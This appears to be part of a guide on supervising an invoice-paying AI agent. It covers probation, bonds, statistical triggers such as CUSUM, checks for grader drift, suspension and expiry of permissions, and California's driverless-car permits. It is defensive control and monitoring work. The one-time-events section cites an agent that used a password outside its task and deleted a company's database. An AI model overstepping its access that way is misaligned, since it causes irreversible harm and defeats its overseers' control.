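The tests allow a few errors because a zero-error rule on a small sample is a poor way to tell good agents from bad ones. An agent with a 0.1% failure rate has a 74% chance of making 300 payments without an error, while one at the break-even rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance. If the test instead allows up to five errors in 3,000 payments, their chances of passing are 92% and 0.3%.

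If errors are independent, the agent with a 0.1% error rate has about a 78% chance of meeting the error limits in all four tests on the first attempt. An agent that did well in the shadow run but got 0.5% of real payments wrong would have less than a 1% chance of reaching full scope. Errors that cluster by supplier would make both estimates less reliable.

After each stage with real payments, the company waits five working days for the last errors to surface, while the agent continues at the old limits. The provider must then increase the bond before the bank raises the limits. The provider can put up the first $50,000 itself, but from the fourth stage an insurer would have to guarantee the rest. By then, the insurer could examine 3,000 shadow invoices and 1,200 supervised or capped payments.

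If the agent fails a test, the provider should explain the errors and fix their cause before a second attempt, and the failure should stay on the record. The company also needs a rule for updates, because the provider will probably release several in seven months. Each new version could replay the 3,000 shadow invoices and every case an earlier version got wrong. If it passes, it takes over at the second stage's limits for a week before returning to the current limits.

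The company doesn't have to finish the schedule. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) predicts that most real applications will stay in the lower three of its five levels of autonomy, where people still direct or supervise the agent. At 50 invoices a day, the agent in this example saves the company $200 a day before subtracting the cost of errors. Moving to 100 would save another $200 a day but add $200,000 to the possible loss. If no insurer will cover the added loss at a reasonable price, the company can leave the agent at the fourth stage.

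## Choosing triggers that detect a fall in performance

An agent that has passed probation can still get worse, and the company that runs it may take weeks to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing fault that began on 5 August 2025 and at first sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different version of the service. A routine change on 29 August sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% two days later. By then two other faults had appeared, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

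Users started complaining in early August, but at first the complaints looked like the usual variation. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month and fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Its regular evaluations had not shown the decline, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

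Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from spring 2026 and traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. One was an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. After its release on 16 April, one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

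In both cases users noticed the decline before the tests detected it. The company in the invented example can't rely on suppliers to report errors, because a supplier who gets paid twice has little reason to complain.

### What to measure

The company has several possible signals, and the most accurate is among the slowest.

| Signal | When the company knows | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed bad payments | After five working days | Leaves out errors that nobody finds |
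| Staff corrections | Same day | Fall when reviewers stop reading |
| Near misses, such as payments the bank blocks | Within minutes | Depend on how strict the controls are |
| Supplier complaints | After days or weeks | Unpaid suppliers complain, overpaid ones rarely do |
| Planted test invoices | Same day | Cover only errors that the testers think of |
| Grades from another model | Within minutes | The grader misses errors and flags good payments |

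*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) recommends tracking near misses and how often an agent hits its hard limits. Near misses are useful because they cause no loss and usually outnumber losses. But if the bank tightens its rules, it will block more payments even though the agent hasn't changed.

Planted invoices avoid the five-day wait. Suppose the company gives the agent 20 difficult test invoices a day, with payments switched off, and the agent normally gets 95% of them right. A trigger set at four failures in a day would give a false alarm about once every 63 working days. If the agent's success rate fell to 80%, the trigger would fire after 1.7 days on average. The company would know that something had changed, but not how many real payments were going wrong.

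A second model can grade every payment, but its own mistakes may hide a real fall in performance. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) found that one such grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of successful runs. It caught every failure in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which the agent had taken in corrupted content, which is closer to misreading an invoice.

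At those overall rates, the grader would flag about 5.4 of the invoice agent's 100 daily payments if 0.5% of them were bad and about 6.2 if 2% were, so a fourfold rise in errors would hardly change the number of flags. The grader is more useful as a filter, because staff who check the five or six flagged payments each day can confirm about half of the errors without waiting for the bank statement.

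### False alarms and delay

Suppose the hypothetical agent's error rate on invoices rises from 0.5%, where its errors cost as much as it saves, to 2%. The company wants to detect the rise quickly without false alarms stopping the agent every week.

A simple trigger is two or more errors in a day's 100 invoices. At an error rate of 0.5%, the chance of this is:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.005 × 0.995⁹⁹ ≈ 9%

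That means a false alarm about every 11 working days. If the error rate rises to 2%, the trigger has a 60% chance of firing each day, so it catches the rise in about 1.7 days once the company knows which payments were bad. With a threshold of three errors, false alarms come 71 days apart, but detection takes 3.1 days. With a threshold of four, false alarms come about 600 working days apart and detection takes about seven working days.

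The right threshold depends on the costs of false alarms and late detection. At 2%, the agent makes 1.5 extra bad payments a day, which cost $1,200. If investigating a false alarm costs $1,000, the two-error trigger wastes about $22,500 a year. That seems too much to spend to avoid about a day of extra losses each time the agent gets worse. Dai and colleagues are right to also include human reviewers' workload in this trade-off, because staff who have investigated 20 false alarms may not look hard at the next one.

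Daily counts also discard information about when errors occur. A trigger set at three errors a day won't fire if two errors occur late on Monday and two early on Tuesday, even though all four happened close together.

### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running score instead of resetting each day. The score rises with every error, falls slightly with every clean result and never drops below zero. The paper *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes CUSUM as a common way to monitor surgeons.

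The user picks an acceptable failure rate and the smallest rate that would be unacceptable, here 0.5% and 2%. The weights are the logarithms of how much likelier each result is at the higher rate:

**error: ln(0.02/0.005) = +1.386**

**clean invoice: ln(0.98/0.995) = −0.0152**

About 91 clean invoices offset the effect of one error on the score. With an alarm threshold of 4 and a score that starts at zero, three errors set off the alarm if no more than 10 clean invoices come between the first error and the last. For four errors the limit is 101 clean invoices, and for five it is 192.

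To find out how long detection takes, the company needs the average change in the score per invoice:

at 2%: 0.02 × 1.386 − 0.98 × 0.0152 ≈ +0.0128

at 0.5%: 0.005 × 1.386 − 0.995 × 0.0152 ≈ −0.0082

For a threshold h, the standard approximations are:

**invoices to detection ≈ (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) / 0.0128**

**invoices between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / 0.0082**

With h = 4, the formulas give about 240 invoices to detection and 6,000 between false alarms. Both figures are too low because the formulas assume that the score lands exactly on 4, whereas it rises in jumps of 1.386 and usually overshoots. Allowing for the jumps gives about 280 and 10,500 invoices, or 2.8 and 105 working days.

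At 100 invoices a day, that is only a modest improvement on the three-error trigger, which has a similar delay and somewhat more false alarms. CUSUM's advantage is much greater at low volume. If the agent pays 10 invoices a day, CUSUM detects the rise in 28 working days, compared with 62 for the two-error trigger, and gives no more false alarms.

CUSUM takes longer to detect a rise smaller than the one it was designed for. If the error rate rises only to 1%, the score tends to drift down between errors, and detection takes about 1,200 invoices. A company that cares about such a rise should use 1% as its unacceptable rate when it calculates the weights.

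The company can use the break-even error rate as the acceptable rate instead of estimating one from the agent's own short record. An alarm for an agent that has always had a 0.8% error rate then isn't really false, because that agent is losing money.

### What the five-day lag costs

The delays so far are measured from when the company learns which payments were bad, which is five working days after the agent makes them. The table adds this lag and counts the extra loss at $1,200 a day. The last column assumes that daily bank checks reduce the lag to one day.

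| Trigger | Days between false alarms | Days to catch the rise, once errors are known | Extra loss, five-day lag | Extra loss, one-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two errors in a day | 11 | 1.7 | $8,000 | $3,200 |
| Three errors in a day | 71 | 3.1 | $9,700 | $4,900 |
| Four errors in a day | 600 | 7.1 | $14,500 | $9,700 |
| CUSUM, threshold 4 | 105 | 2.8 | $9,400 | $4,600 |

The lag adds $6,000 whichever trigger the company chooses. Daily bank checks save $4,800 without adding false alarms. Replacing CUSUM with the two-error trigger saves $1,400 per rise but causes nearly ten times as many false alarms.

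Incomplete evidence can be more useful than complete evidence if it arrives sooner. If the grading model's flags let staff confirm 55% of errors on the day they happen, a CUSUM on those errors would catch the rise in about five days, compared with 7.8 days if staff wait for the bank statements to reveal all the errors. If the grader caught only 18% of errors, as with Dubey's corrupted content, the same method would take about 16 days, and waiting for the bank statements would be faster. Staff could plant known errors to measure what share the grader catches.

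The choice of statistical trigger hardly matters for a fault that sends every payment to the wrong account. CUSUM would fire on the third confirmed error, but by then the agent would have caused the full $400,000 loss.

### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

An ordinary significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate is designed for one look at the data. A company that repeats it every day risks a false alarm each time. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a repeated test on the scores of a model that grades other models' answers. The test compared recent scores with a baseline after every new result, which Li describes as the usual industry practice. It gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

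Several popular detectors have a milder form of the same defect. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that one of them, ADWIN, limits false alarms within each window of data but not over the whole stream, because the number of windows keeps growing.

An "anytime-valid" test solves this by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone looks. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the invoice agent's error rate has risen. Each error multiplies the gambler's money by 4 (0.02/0.005), and each clean invoice multiplies it by 0.985 (0.98/0.995). If the error rate is still 0.5%, the bet is fair:

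0.005 × 4 + 0.995 × 0.985 ≈ 1

Jean Ville published a proof in 1939 that a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. The company can therefore check after every invoice, for years, and raise the alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever flagging a healthy agent. In Li's comparison, a test of this type with a 10% limit on false alarms gave them in 3% of unchanged streams.

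CUSUM is the same bet, except that the gambler's money is topped up to $1 whenever it falls below that. (The CUSUM weights are the logarithms of the multipliers.) The top-ups let CUSUM detect a later fall in performance quickly, but they also guarantee a false alarm eventually. Without them, the $1 typically shrinks to less than a tenth of a cent after 1,000 invoices at the healthy rate of 0.5%, and a rise to 2% would then take about 900 invoices to detect instead of 280. The company could restart the bet every week, but then it would accept up to a 5% chance of a false alarm every week.

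CUSUM seems the better choice for an agent that runs for years and is likely to get worse at some point. Anytime-valid tests suit questions with a natural starting point, such as whether last night's update made the agent worse.

Some tools combine the invoice company's two types of evidence, a few human checks and many model grades. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a software library that does this in batches, for instance weekly, with an anytime-valid alarm. Its guarantee is approximate and requires enough human labels in each batch. If staff check 100 payments a week and 0.5% are bad, the sample will contain no errors in about six weeks out of ten, so the method suits tasks that fail more often better.

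These methods have only recently been applied to agents, mostly in experiments. *Many Steps into One* (2026) uses CUSUM to decide when an agent should stop reusing stored reasoning. Dubey applied CUSUM within each of 2,823 runs by agents in three software frameworks, adding up small signs of trouble from step to step. The accumulated score helped most when the agent kept working for at least nine steps after something went wrong. In shorter runs, it was little better than judging each step separately.

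The alarm thresholds in that study also didn't carry over from one model to another. When calibrated on one small model, the monitor gave false alarms in 75% of a different model's healthy runs, but it worked well once Dubey recalibrated it. A company that changes its agent's model should expect to recalibrate any trigger based on the agent's behaviour. A trigger based on confirmed bad payments doesn't need this recalibration, because an $800 loss is the same under any model.

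### Sudden and gradual falls

A trigger can activate when performance is low or when it drops sharply. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated both kinds of trigger in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*. Their simulated agent has a readiness score that combines trust, stability and risk and determines which of six levels of authority the agent should hold.

One rule cuts authority immediately, but only if the score falls by more than 0.10 in a single interval. The alternative, called symmetric, lowers authority by one level after three consecutive readings that are clearly too low for the current level. The researchers tested both rules on the same 100 simulated histories, in which performance fell by about 0.31 on average and stayed low until the 20-interval degradation period ended. They then spread the same fall over 5, 10 or 20 intervals.

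| Length of the fall | Runs in which the sharp-drop rule cut authority | Intervals (of 20) with too much authority, sharp-drop rule | Intervals (of 20) with too much authority, symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 100 of 100 | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| 5 intervals | 4 of 100 | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| 10 intervals | None | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| 20 intervals | None | 15.9 | 9.9 |

The sharp-drop rule was excellent at detecting sudden falls but almost useless for gradual ones. When the fall took 10 or 20 intervals, no single step was large enough to trigger the rule, however low the score eventually went. The symmetric rule was slower but worked about equally well however quickly performance fell.

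All the data are synthetic, with no real agent and no actual permissions attached to the levels of authority. The same readiness score both drove the rules and defined how much authority was too much. But the failure follows from the logic of the rule, so it would affect a real agent too.

The invoice company could easily make this mistake. Suppose its trigger fires when a week's errors are at least double the previous week's, and the agent's error rate rises from 0.5% to 0.7%, 1%, 1.4% and 2% in successive weeks. The rate has quadrupled without doubling in any week. CUSUM would catch this because it compares every invoice with the same fixed rates. The medical review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) also recommends CUSUM for subtle, gradual changes.

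A baseline that the company keeps updating from recent results can also miss a gradual decline, since each slightly worse month becomes normal. However, Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, cites research suggesting that fixed baselines may not suit agents that learn or face changing inputs. The company can therefore update the baseline, but only after someone has reviewed the reasons for doing so.

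Shihab and colleagues suggest reacting immediately to a sharp drop in performance, with a fallback based on its level, but they haven't tested the combination. It seems sensible for payments, because a bad update can cause a sudden fall and a slow change in suppliers' invoices can cause a gradual one. The company could run CUSUM alongside a rule that four bad payments in a day always trigger an alarm.

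### A worse agent, harder invoices or a changed yardstick

The error count can rise because the agent has become less accurate, the invoices have become harder, or the company has changed how it measures errors. Weber and Taneja similarly distinguish a regression in the agent, which calls for a rollback, from a change in the grading criteria, which calls for revising the old results.

Suppose, as before, that the hypothetical agent gets 0.1% of simple invoices and 3% of complicated ones wrong. If the share of complicated invoices rises from 10% to 30%, the overall error rate rises from 0.39% to 0.97%, even though the agent's error rate on each kind hasn't changed.

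Hospitals have the same problem with surgeons who take on sicker patients, and they correct for it by adjusting the CUSUM weights. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the formulas, in which p is the expected risk of the case and R is the increase in the odds of failure that the chart should detect:

**error: ln(R / (1 − p + Rp))**

**clean result: ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp))**

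With R = 4, an error adds about 1.4 to the score for a simple invoice and 1.3 for a complicated one. But processing a complicated invoice without error subtracts 0.086, almost 30 times as much as for a simple one. An agent that handles more complicated invoices therefore gets credit for the ones it gets right.

In simulations, Steiner and Woodall (2016, *Debate*) found that this adjusted chart detected changes in surgical results much better than a widely used running display. They also warn that pooling results over a long period can delay detection. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* shows that even with the adjustment, the mix of patients can significantly change how often the chart gives false alarms, so the company should recalculate its threshold if its mix of invoices changes a lot.

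The company also needs an unadjusted trigger to show whether the agent is still worth using. At an error rate of 0.97%, bad payments cost $776 a day and the agent saves only $400, regardless of who is at fault. Staff can use the adjusted chart to help find the cause.

Separate charts for different types of invoice can reveal a decline that an overall average hides. When Li made quality fall slightly in just one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, while separate monitors did. However, separate charts produce more false alarms. If five charts each give a false alarm every 105 working days, together they will give one about every 21.

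The company can check whether the agent itself has changed by rerunning it on a fixed set of old invoices. On the 3,000 invoices from the shadow run, an agent with a 0.5% error rate would make about 15 errors and one with a 2% rate about 60, a clear difference. A rerun can still miss a fault that appears only in live use. One of the Claude Code faults in 2026 affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm its cause.

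The grading standard can change without anyone at the company changing it, particularly if another model does the grading and the developer updates that model. Li's solution is to have the grading model regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Since neither the answers nor the human grades change, a shift in the new scores can only come from the grader.

Li tested this with a real update, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which made the grades slightly more generous. When the method used 200 fixed answers and regraded one for every five new items, it detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 answers regraded a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 7% of runs.

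A stricter grader is easier to notice, because the agent's scores fall and somebody investigates. But if the company checks the grader too rarely, it may blame the agent. When Li simulated a harsher grader and used the smaller set of fixed answers, the method attributed the change to the system under test in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset. A more generous grader could be worse for the invoice company, because it can hide a real decline without setting off an alarm. A change in the fixed payments' grades in either direction should therefore trigger a review.

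The error count can also change because people change the definition of an error. If a new manager starts counting late payments as errors, the count goes up even if the agent performs as well as before. The company should write down its definition and, if it changes it, apply the new one to past results before comparing them with new ones.

### Events that need no statistics

Some events should set off a trigger the first time they happen, because they almost never occur when the agent is working properly or because a second one could be ruinous. The invented company might choose these:

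| Event | Why one is enough |
|---|---|
| A payment to an account that isn't on the approved list | The same fault or fraud could redirect every later payment |
| An attempt to make more than 100 payments in a day | The agent may be stuck in a loop |
| Use of a password or system outside the task | The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did this first |
| Missing or altered log entries | The company can't trust its other measurements |

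An attempt should count even if the bank blocks it. The block prevents the loss, but the agent may next try something that nobody has blocked.

Each event needs a narrow definition. Suppliers often change banks, so an agent that merely notes new account details and asks staff to confirm them is doing its job. If an agent that is working properly trips a check once in 100,000 payments, the company gets a false alarm about every four years. If it trips the check once in 1,000 payments, the company gets a false alarm every two weeks, and the check belongs on a CUSUM chart instead.

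Dubey's results support fixed checks of this kind. One check recalculated the total in an agent's answer from the data the agent had received. It caught 60% of failures without flagging any of 63 healthy runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of healthy runs. Adding a check that the agent had taken every required step raised the share caught to 96%. Dubey had planted most of the failures, so the checks may catch a smaller share of failures that nobody has anticipated.

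Zero false alarms in 63 runs is also weak evidence. By the rule of three, the true rate could be almost 5%, which at 100 invoices a day would stop the invoice agent five times a day. Another check, which tested whether the data reaching the agent had a possible format, flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, but it could still raise a false alarm every six working days at the same volume. The company should run each check on several thousand past invoices before it lets a single hit stop the agent.

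A change of model should also be a trigger, even before any errors appear, because the company's evidence comes from the old version. Providers don't always announce such changes. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 online model services for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the first token of its reply. Abrupt shifts in these probabilities pointed to 37 changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The researchers couldn't confirm what had happened, because when they had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, none gave any details.

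The probe costs about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1 prices. It detects a change but not whether the model is better or worse, so the invoice company would rerun its test invoices whenever the probe detected one. On one large marketplace, only 23% of the services Chauvin and colleagues could reach supplied the probabilities the probe requires. The probe also can't detect changes in the software around a model, such as the instruction that made Claude Code worse in April 2026. The contract should therefore require the provider to announce every change to the agent's model, instructions and tools before it takes effect.

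## Deciding what happens when a trigger fires

Some of the damage may already have happened by the time a trigger fires. The hypothetical invoice agent makes 500 payments in the five working days before the company learns which ones were bad, and suspending the agent doesn't reverse those. The company should start by comparing the 500 payments with their purchase orders and asking the bank to recall any that look wrong. It also has to decide what the agent may do next.

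### Six responses and what they cost

The company's options, from mildest to most severe, are to check more payments after they go out, have staff release every payment, lower the agent's limits, demand a larger bond, suspend the agent until someone finds the cause, or withdraw it from the task. Unlike the other options, a larger bond only changes who pays for bad payments and doesn't prevent them.

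Suppose approving a draft costs $2 in staff time and staff catch 90% of bad drafts. As before, the agent saves $4 an invoice and a bad payment costs $800, or $360 when payments average $400. The table shows the company's gain or loss per day.

| Response | Agent is sound (0.1% errors) | Errors have risen to 2% | Every payment is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | +$320 | −$1,200 | −$79,600 |
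| Staff approve all 100 payments | +$192 | +$40 | −$7,800 |
| Limit of 10 payments and $4,000 a day | +$36 | −$32 | −$3,560 |
| Suspension | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The best response depends on how likely each kind of fault is. A simple rule is to tighten the restrictions when:

**chance of a fault × daily loss avoided > chance of no fault × daily gain given up**

When the error rate may have risen to 2%, requiring approval saves $1,240 a day if the rise is real and costs $128 a day if it isn't, so it is worthwhile when the chance of a real rise is above about 9%. Suppose the agent gets worse once a year and the CUSUM chart, the running score of errors described earlier, gives a false alarm every 105 working days. About 30% of alarms would then be real, which is enough to justify requiring approval. An alarm doesn't justify suspension, because approval leaves the company better off than suspension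 whether or not the rise is real.

Suspension is better than approval once the chance of a fault that affects every payment is above about 2.4%. A single payment to an account that isn't on the approved list probably raises the chance above that level. The company should therefore respond more severely to weak evidence of a huge loss than to strong evidence of a small one.

When a trigger has a narrow cause, the company should restrict only the affected work. If all the errors are in foreign-currency invoices, the company can stop giving those to the agent and let the agent keep handling the rest.

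### Signals, triggers and actions

Dai and colleagues propose linking each signal to a preset action and a named person who takes over if the problem escalates. In their loop, crossing a hard threshold narrows what the system may do. If the breaches persist, the system switches to a conservative policy. If the risk stays high, a person must authorise each commitment.

One conceptual paper gives the example of a factory that supplies a distribution centre. One warning sign is that orders to the factory vary much more than customer demand does. When this happens, the system falls back on a base-stock rule, which orders just enough to return stock to a fixed level. Continued breaches require human authorisation. The paper doesn't test this process.

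The invoice company could use a similar fallback, a conventional program that pays an invoice only if it exactly matches a purchase order and a delivery record. The program would share none of the language model's weaknesses. If 70 of the 100 daily invoices matched, staff would have to process the other 30, which would cost an extra $120 a day instead of the $400 it costs for them to process all 100.

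Dai and colleagues bring in people last, which makes sense for stock control because a simple ordering rule can run for weeks. Payments are harder to reverse, so the company should require human approval earlier. It should still follow their advice to log the system's state, the trigger, the action and the reason each time, since it may need those records to claim on the bond.

### Automatic steps and who may reverse them

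Software should carry out the steps that are easy to undo, such as suspending the agent. Suspending an agent that is working properly costs the company $320 a day, while waiting a day for a manager to act on a serious fault could cost $80,000. A person should decide whether to withdraw the agent, claim on the bond or end the contract, because those steps are hard to undo and rarely urgent once the agent has stopped.

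Any employee should be able to pause the agent, but restoring its limits should take two people who don't benefit from its success, such as the finance director and an internal auditor. The provider can supply evidence but shouldn't make the decision. Shajari adds that the agent must not be able to rewrite its own permissions through any part of the system it controls.

Stopping an agent isn't always safe. A payroll agent that stops on payday leaves people without wages, and a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane is a hazard. A pause of a few days does little harm when an agent is handling supplier invoices that aren't due for several weeks. The company therefore needs to decide before deployment what a safe stop would be for each task.

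### Permissions that depend on current evidence

Shajari's framework recalculates an agent's authority when the evidence behind it changes. The user sets a limit on what the agent may do. The system then checks which test results are still valid and apply to current conditions, and the user's policy determines how much authority those results justify, up to that limit.

In the paper's main example, a trading agent has passed its tests under certain assumptions about market volatility. A severe disruption makes prices swing far more widely. The agent hasn't changed, but its tests no longer show that it can trade safely in this market. The policy might reduce the agent's position limits, require a person to approve each order, or restrict it to recommending trades.

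Doubts about the agent's own behaviour can also lead to restrictions. If there is good evidence that untrusted text is influencing the agent, the policy might let it keep analysing the market but require a person to approve the affected orders. One odd decision needn't lead to a restriction, since an agent can have good reasons to change its mind. The policy can require repeated or independent evidence unless the behaviour is severe.

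Orders already in a queue need separate treatment. Suppose the system approves an order under version 41 of the agent's authority, but a cut to the agent's trading limit creates version 42 before the order goes out. The gateway to the broker compares the version numbers, rejects the order and requires a new decision under the current limit. The invoice company has the same problem if its agent schedules each day's payments for the following morning. A trigger that fires overnight should make the bank hold all 100 payments, because otherwise they will go out even though the agent has been suspended.

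In scripted tests with the simulated broker, Shajari's prototype reduced and restored authority and rejected outdated orders. The framework relies on other tools to detect trouble, so a company that adopted it would still need good triggers.

### Replacing an agent in the middle of a job

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a conceptual paper from Google DeepMind, bases the response on whether the failed work can be undone. If it can, the system may automatically give the task to another agent. If the task is critical and irreversible, a failure must lead to immediate termination or a decision by a person. If the invoice agent fails, another agent could automatically take over its unfinished drafts, but a person should deal with payments already sent.

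Switching agents mid-task wastes work and adds costs, and Tomašev and colleagues say the decision must account for this. For payments, the worst of these costs is probably paying an invoice twice. If the agent stops after about 40 of the day's 100 invoices, some payments may have gone through without a confirmation. Staff should sort the invoices into paid, unpaid and unknown, and check the unknown ones with the bank before anyone pays them. They should also cancel the old agent's access before its replacement starts, or both might pay the same invoice.

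The paper suggests that the contract name a backup agent, which would take over automatically, for an agreed payment, if the original agent failed to prove its progress by a deadline. A backup on the same model may have the same fault, and one that has never paid an invoice has no track record. The company could choose a backup on a different model and give it ten invoices each working day, so that it has handled about 2,500 after a year.

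Tomašev and colleagues say that if tasks are auctioned, an agent that defaults may have to pay any extra amount its replacement charges. This resembles a surety's duty to cover the extra cost of finishing a building. Using staff instead of the invoice agent costs the company an extra $400 a day, or $8,000 over 20 working days. The bond covers this extra cost only if the contract lists it as a loss.

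The contract should also protect the provider. Tomašev and colleagues recommend compensation for cancelled tasks. The invoice provider loses $100 in fees for each day of suspension. If the company reimbursed those fees after false alarms, four such days a year would cost it $400, and the provider would have less reason to dispute every trigger.

### When staff can't take over

Staff cost $5 per invoice, which at $30 an hour is ten minutes' work. Processing 100 invoices a day therefore takes them almost 17 hours, more than two people can work in a normal day. A company that has moved those employees to other jobs can't suspend its agent for long, and its managers will be tempted to restore the agent too early.

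The remaining staff may also be out of practice. If they process ten invoices a day by hand, the company gives up $40 a day in savings, or $10,000 a year, but some employees will still know how to use the payment system and which suppliers cause trouble. An occasional full day without the agent would show whether staff could still take over.

Approving the agent's drafts is quicker, at about four minutes each, but 100 drafts still take nearly seven hours. Tomašev and colleagues point out the need to establish how many agents one person can oversee without getting too tired or making too many errors. If several departments use the same model, one bad update could send all their work to the same reviewers on the same morning.

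Reviewers with too much to read may approve everything by reflex. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If staff caught the same share of bad drafts, at an error rate of 2%, requiring approval would reduce the company's daily loss only from $1,200 to $1,182.

The agent's daily limit should therefore fall to the number of drafts that staff have time to read. If one person has four hours a day, the limit is 60 drafts, and the invoices with the latest due dates wait. An unanswered request should never count as approval. Shajari's framework also prevents an action from going ahead while it is on hold or awaiting a person's decision.

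### Authority that switches on and off

If the company restores an agent's old limits after one day without an error, a bad agent can soon get them back. At a 2% error rate, an agent limited to ten payments a day has an 82% chance of making no errors that day. It would probably regain its old limits the next day, trigger another alarm within days, and lose them again.

Tomašev and colleagues warn of a similar problem in markets where tasks pass back and forth between barely qualified agents. They suggest waiting periods before an agent can bid again, slower changes to reputation scores and higher fees for frequent reassignment. The company could require a minimum number of successful cases before restoration and a waiting period of at least five working days so that recent errors have time to surface.

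Because staff find errors late, the company can also penalize the agent twice for one fault. In the week after a suspension, staff will still be finding bad payments from the week before it, and these could fire the trigger again just after the provider has fixed the cause. The company should therefore record each error under the date of the payment, not the date staff found it.

### Demanding a larger bond after a failure

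A failure often shows that the bond is too small, just when the provider is least able to increase it. Suppose the company learns from a fraud that it would recover only 20% of misdirected money instead of 60%, which raises the maximum credible loss from $400,000 to $700,000. Locking up the extra $300,000 would cost the provider $30,000 a year, more than its $25,000 fee. The provider may also be paying claims and repairing the agent, and its insurer or surety will have seen the same failure.

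The company can reduce the agent's work to fit the existing bond. Bad payments now cost $1,400 each, so the $400,000 bond covers five days at 57 payments a day. If a claim instead reduces the bond to $360,000 while bad payments still cost $800, the limit should drop to 90 payments a day until the provider refills the bond. The provider can decide whether the extra work is worth a larger bond.

The provider could also build a reserve while the agent is performing well. Setting aside 20 cents an invoice would add $5,000 a year, which would help refill the bond after small claims but wouldn't cover a $300,000 increase.

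### Expiry dates and model updates

A permission with no expiry date can outlast the evidence for it and the employees who remember why they granted it. The company could let the agent's full-scope permission expire every 90 days unless someone reviews the agent's recent payments, the staff's record of catching planted errors and the size of the bond. If nobody does the review, the agent should drop to 50 payments a day rather than stop, so that suppliers don't go unpaid because a reviewer is on holiday. Permission for an unusual action, such as paying one $50,000 invoice, should expire the same day.

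Restrictions shouldn't expire automatically. If a suspension ends after two weeks regardless of what has been learned, the agent regains its authority even if no one has found the fault.

A model update should end the permissions that depended on tests of the old model. Shajari describes three responses to such a change. The user can reduce important permissions until there is new evidence, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep them all if the earlier tests explicitly covered that kind of change. The last two are hard to justify for a new language model, because a change meant to improve how it handles one kind of invoice may affect how it handles the others.

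The invented company therefore replays old invoices through each new version and limits it to supervised payments for a week, as its probation schedule requires. If an urgent security fix has to take effect before the replay is finished, the agent should run at the lower limits or not at all. The contract should also require the provider to keep the previous version available, so that the company can return to it if the update fails its tests. The old evidence then applies again if nothing else has changed.

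### California's driverless-car permits

California regulates driverless cars through financial guarantees, staged permits and suspensions. To test on public roads, a manufacturer must show that it can pay $5 million in court judgments for injury, death or property damage. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* accepts insurance, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance as proof. For commercial service, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* accepts the same kinds of guarantee, in the amount set by the state's Vehicle Code.

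The $5 million doesn't grow with the number of test cars, much like the old minimum bonds for drilling. The guarantee is also for compensating victims. A surety bond for commercial service, for instance, pays only if a victim wins a final court judgment and the manufacturer fails to pay it.

In California, manufacturers of autonomous vehicles test with a safety driver, then without one, and then apply for commercial service. Rules adopted in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious crash shows only that such crashes probably happen less than once in about 16,700 miles. The mileage alone is weak evidence, and the state also requires a "safety case", a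 structured argument backed by evidence that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk.

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was involved in a collision in San Francisco that seriously injured a pedestrian. A hit-and-run driver had struck the victim, and the Cruise car then dragged them for 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023). On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, with immediate effect.

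California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds:

- The vehicles' performance showed that they weren't safe for the public.
- Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology.
- Its conduct made testing an unreasonable risk to the public.
- Public safety required an immediate suspension.

KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reported that Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision.

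The suspension had no end date, but the DMV told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so in effect the DMV demoted it to the first stage.

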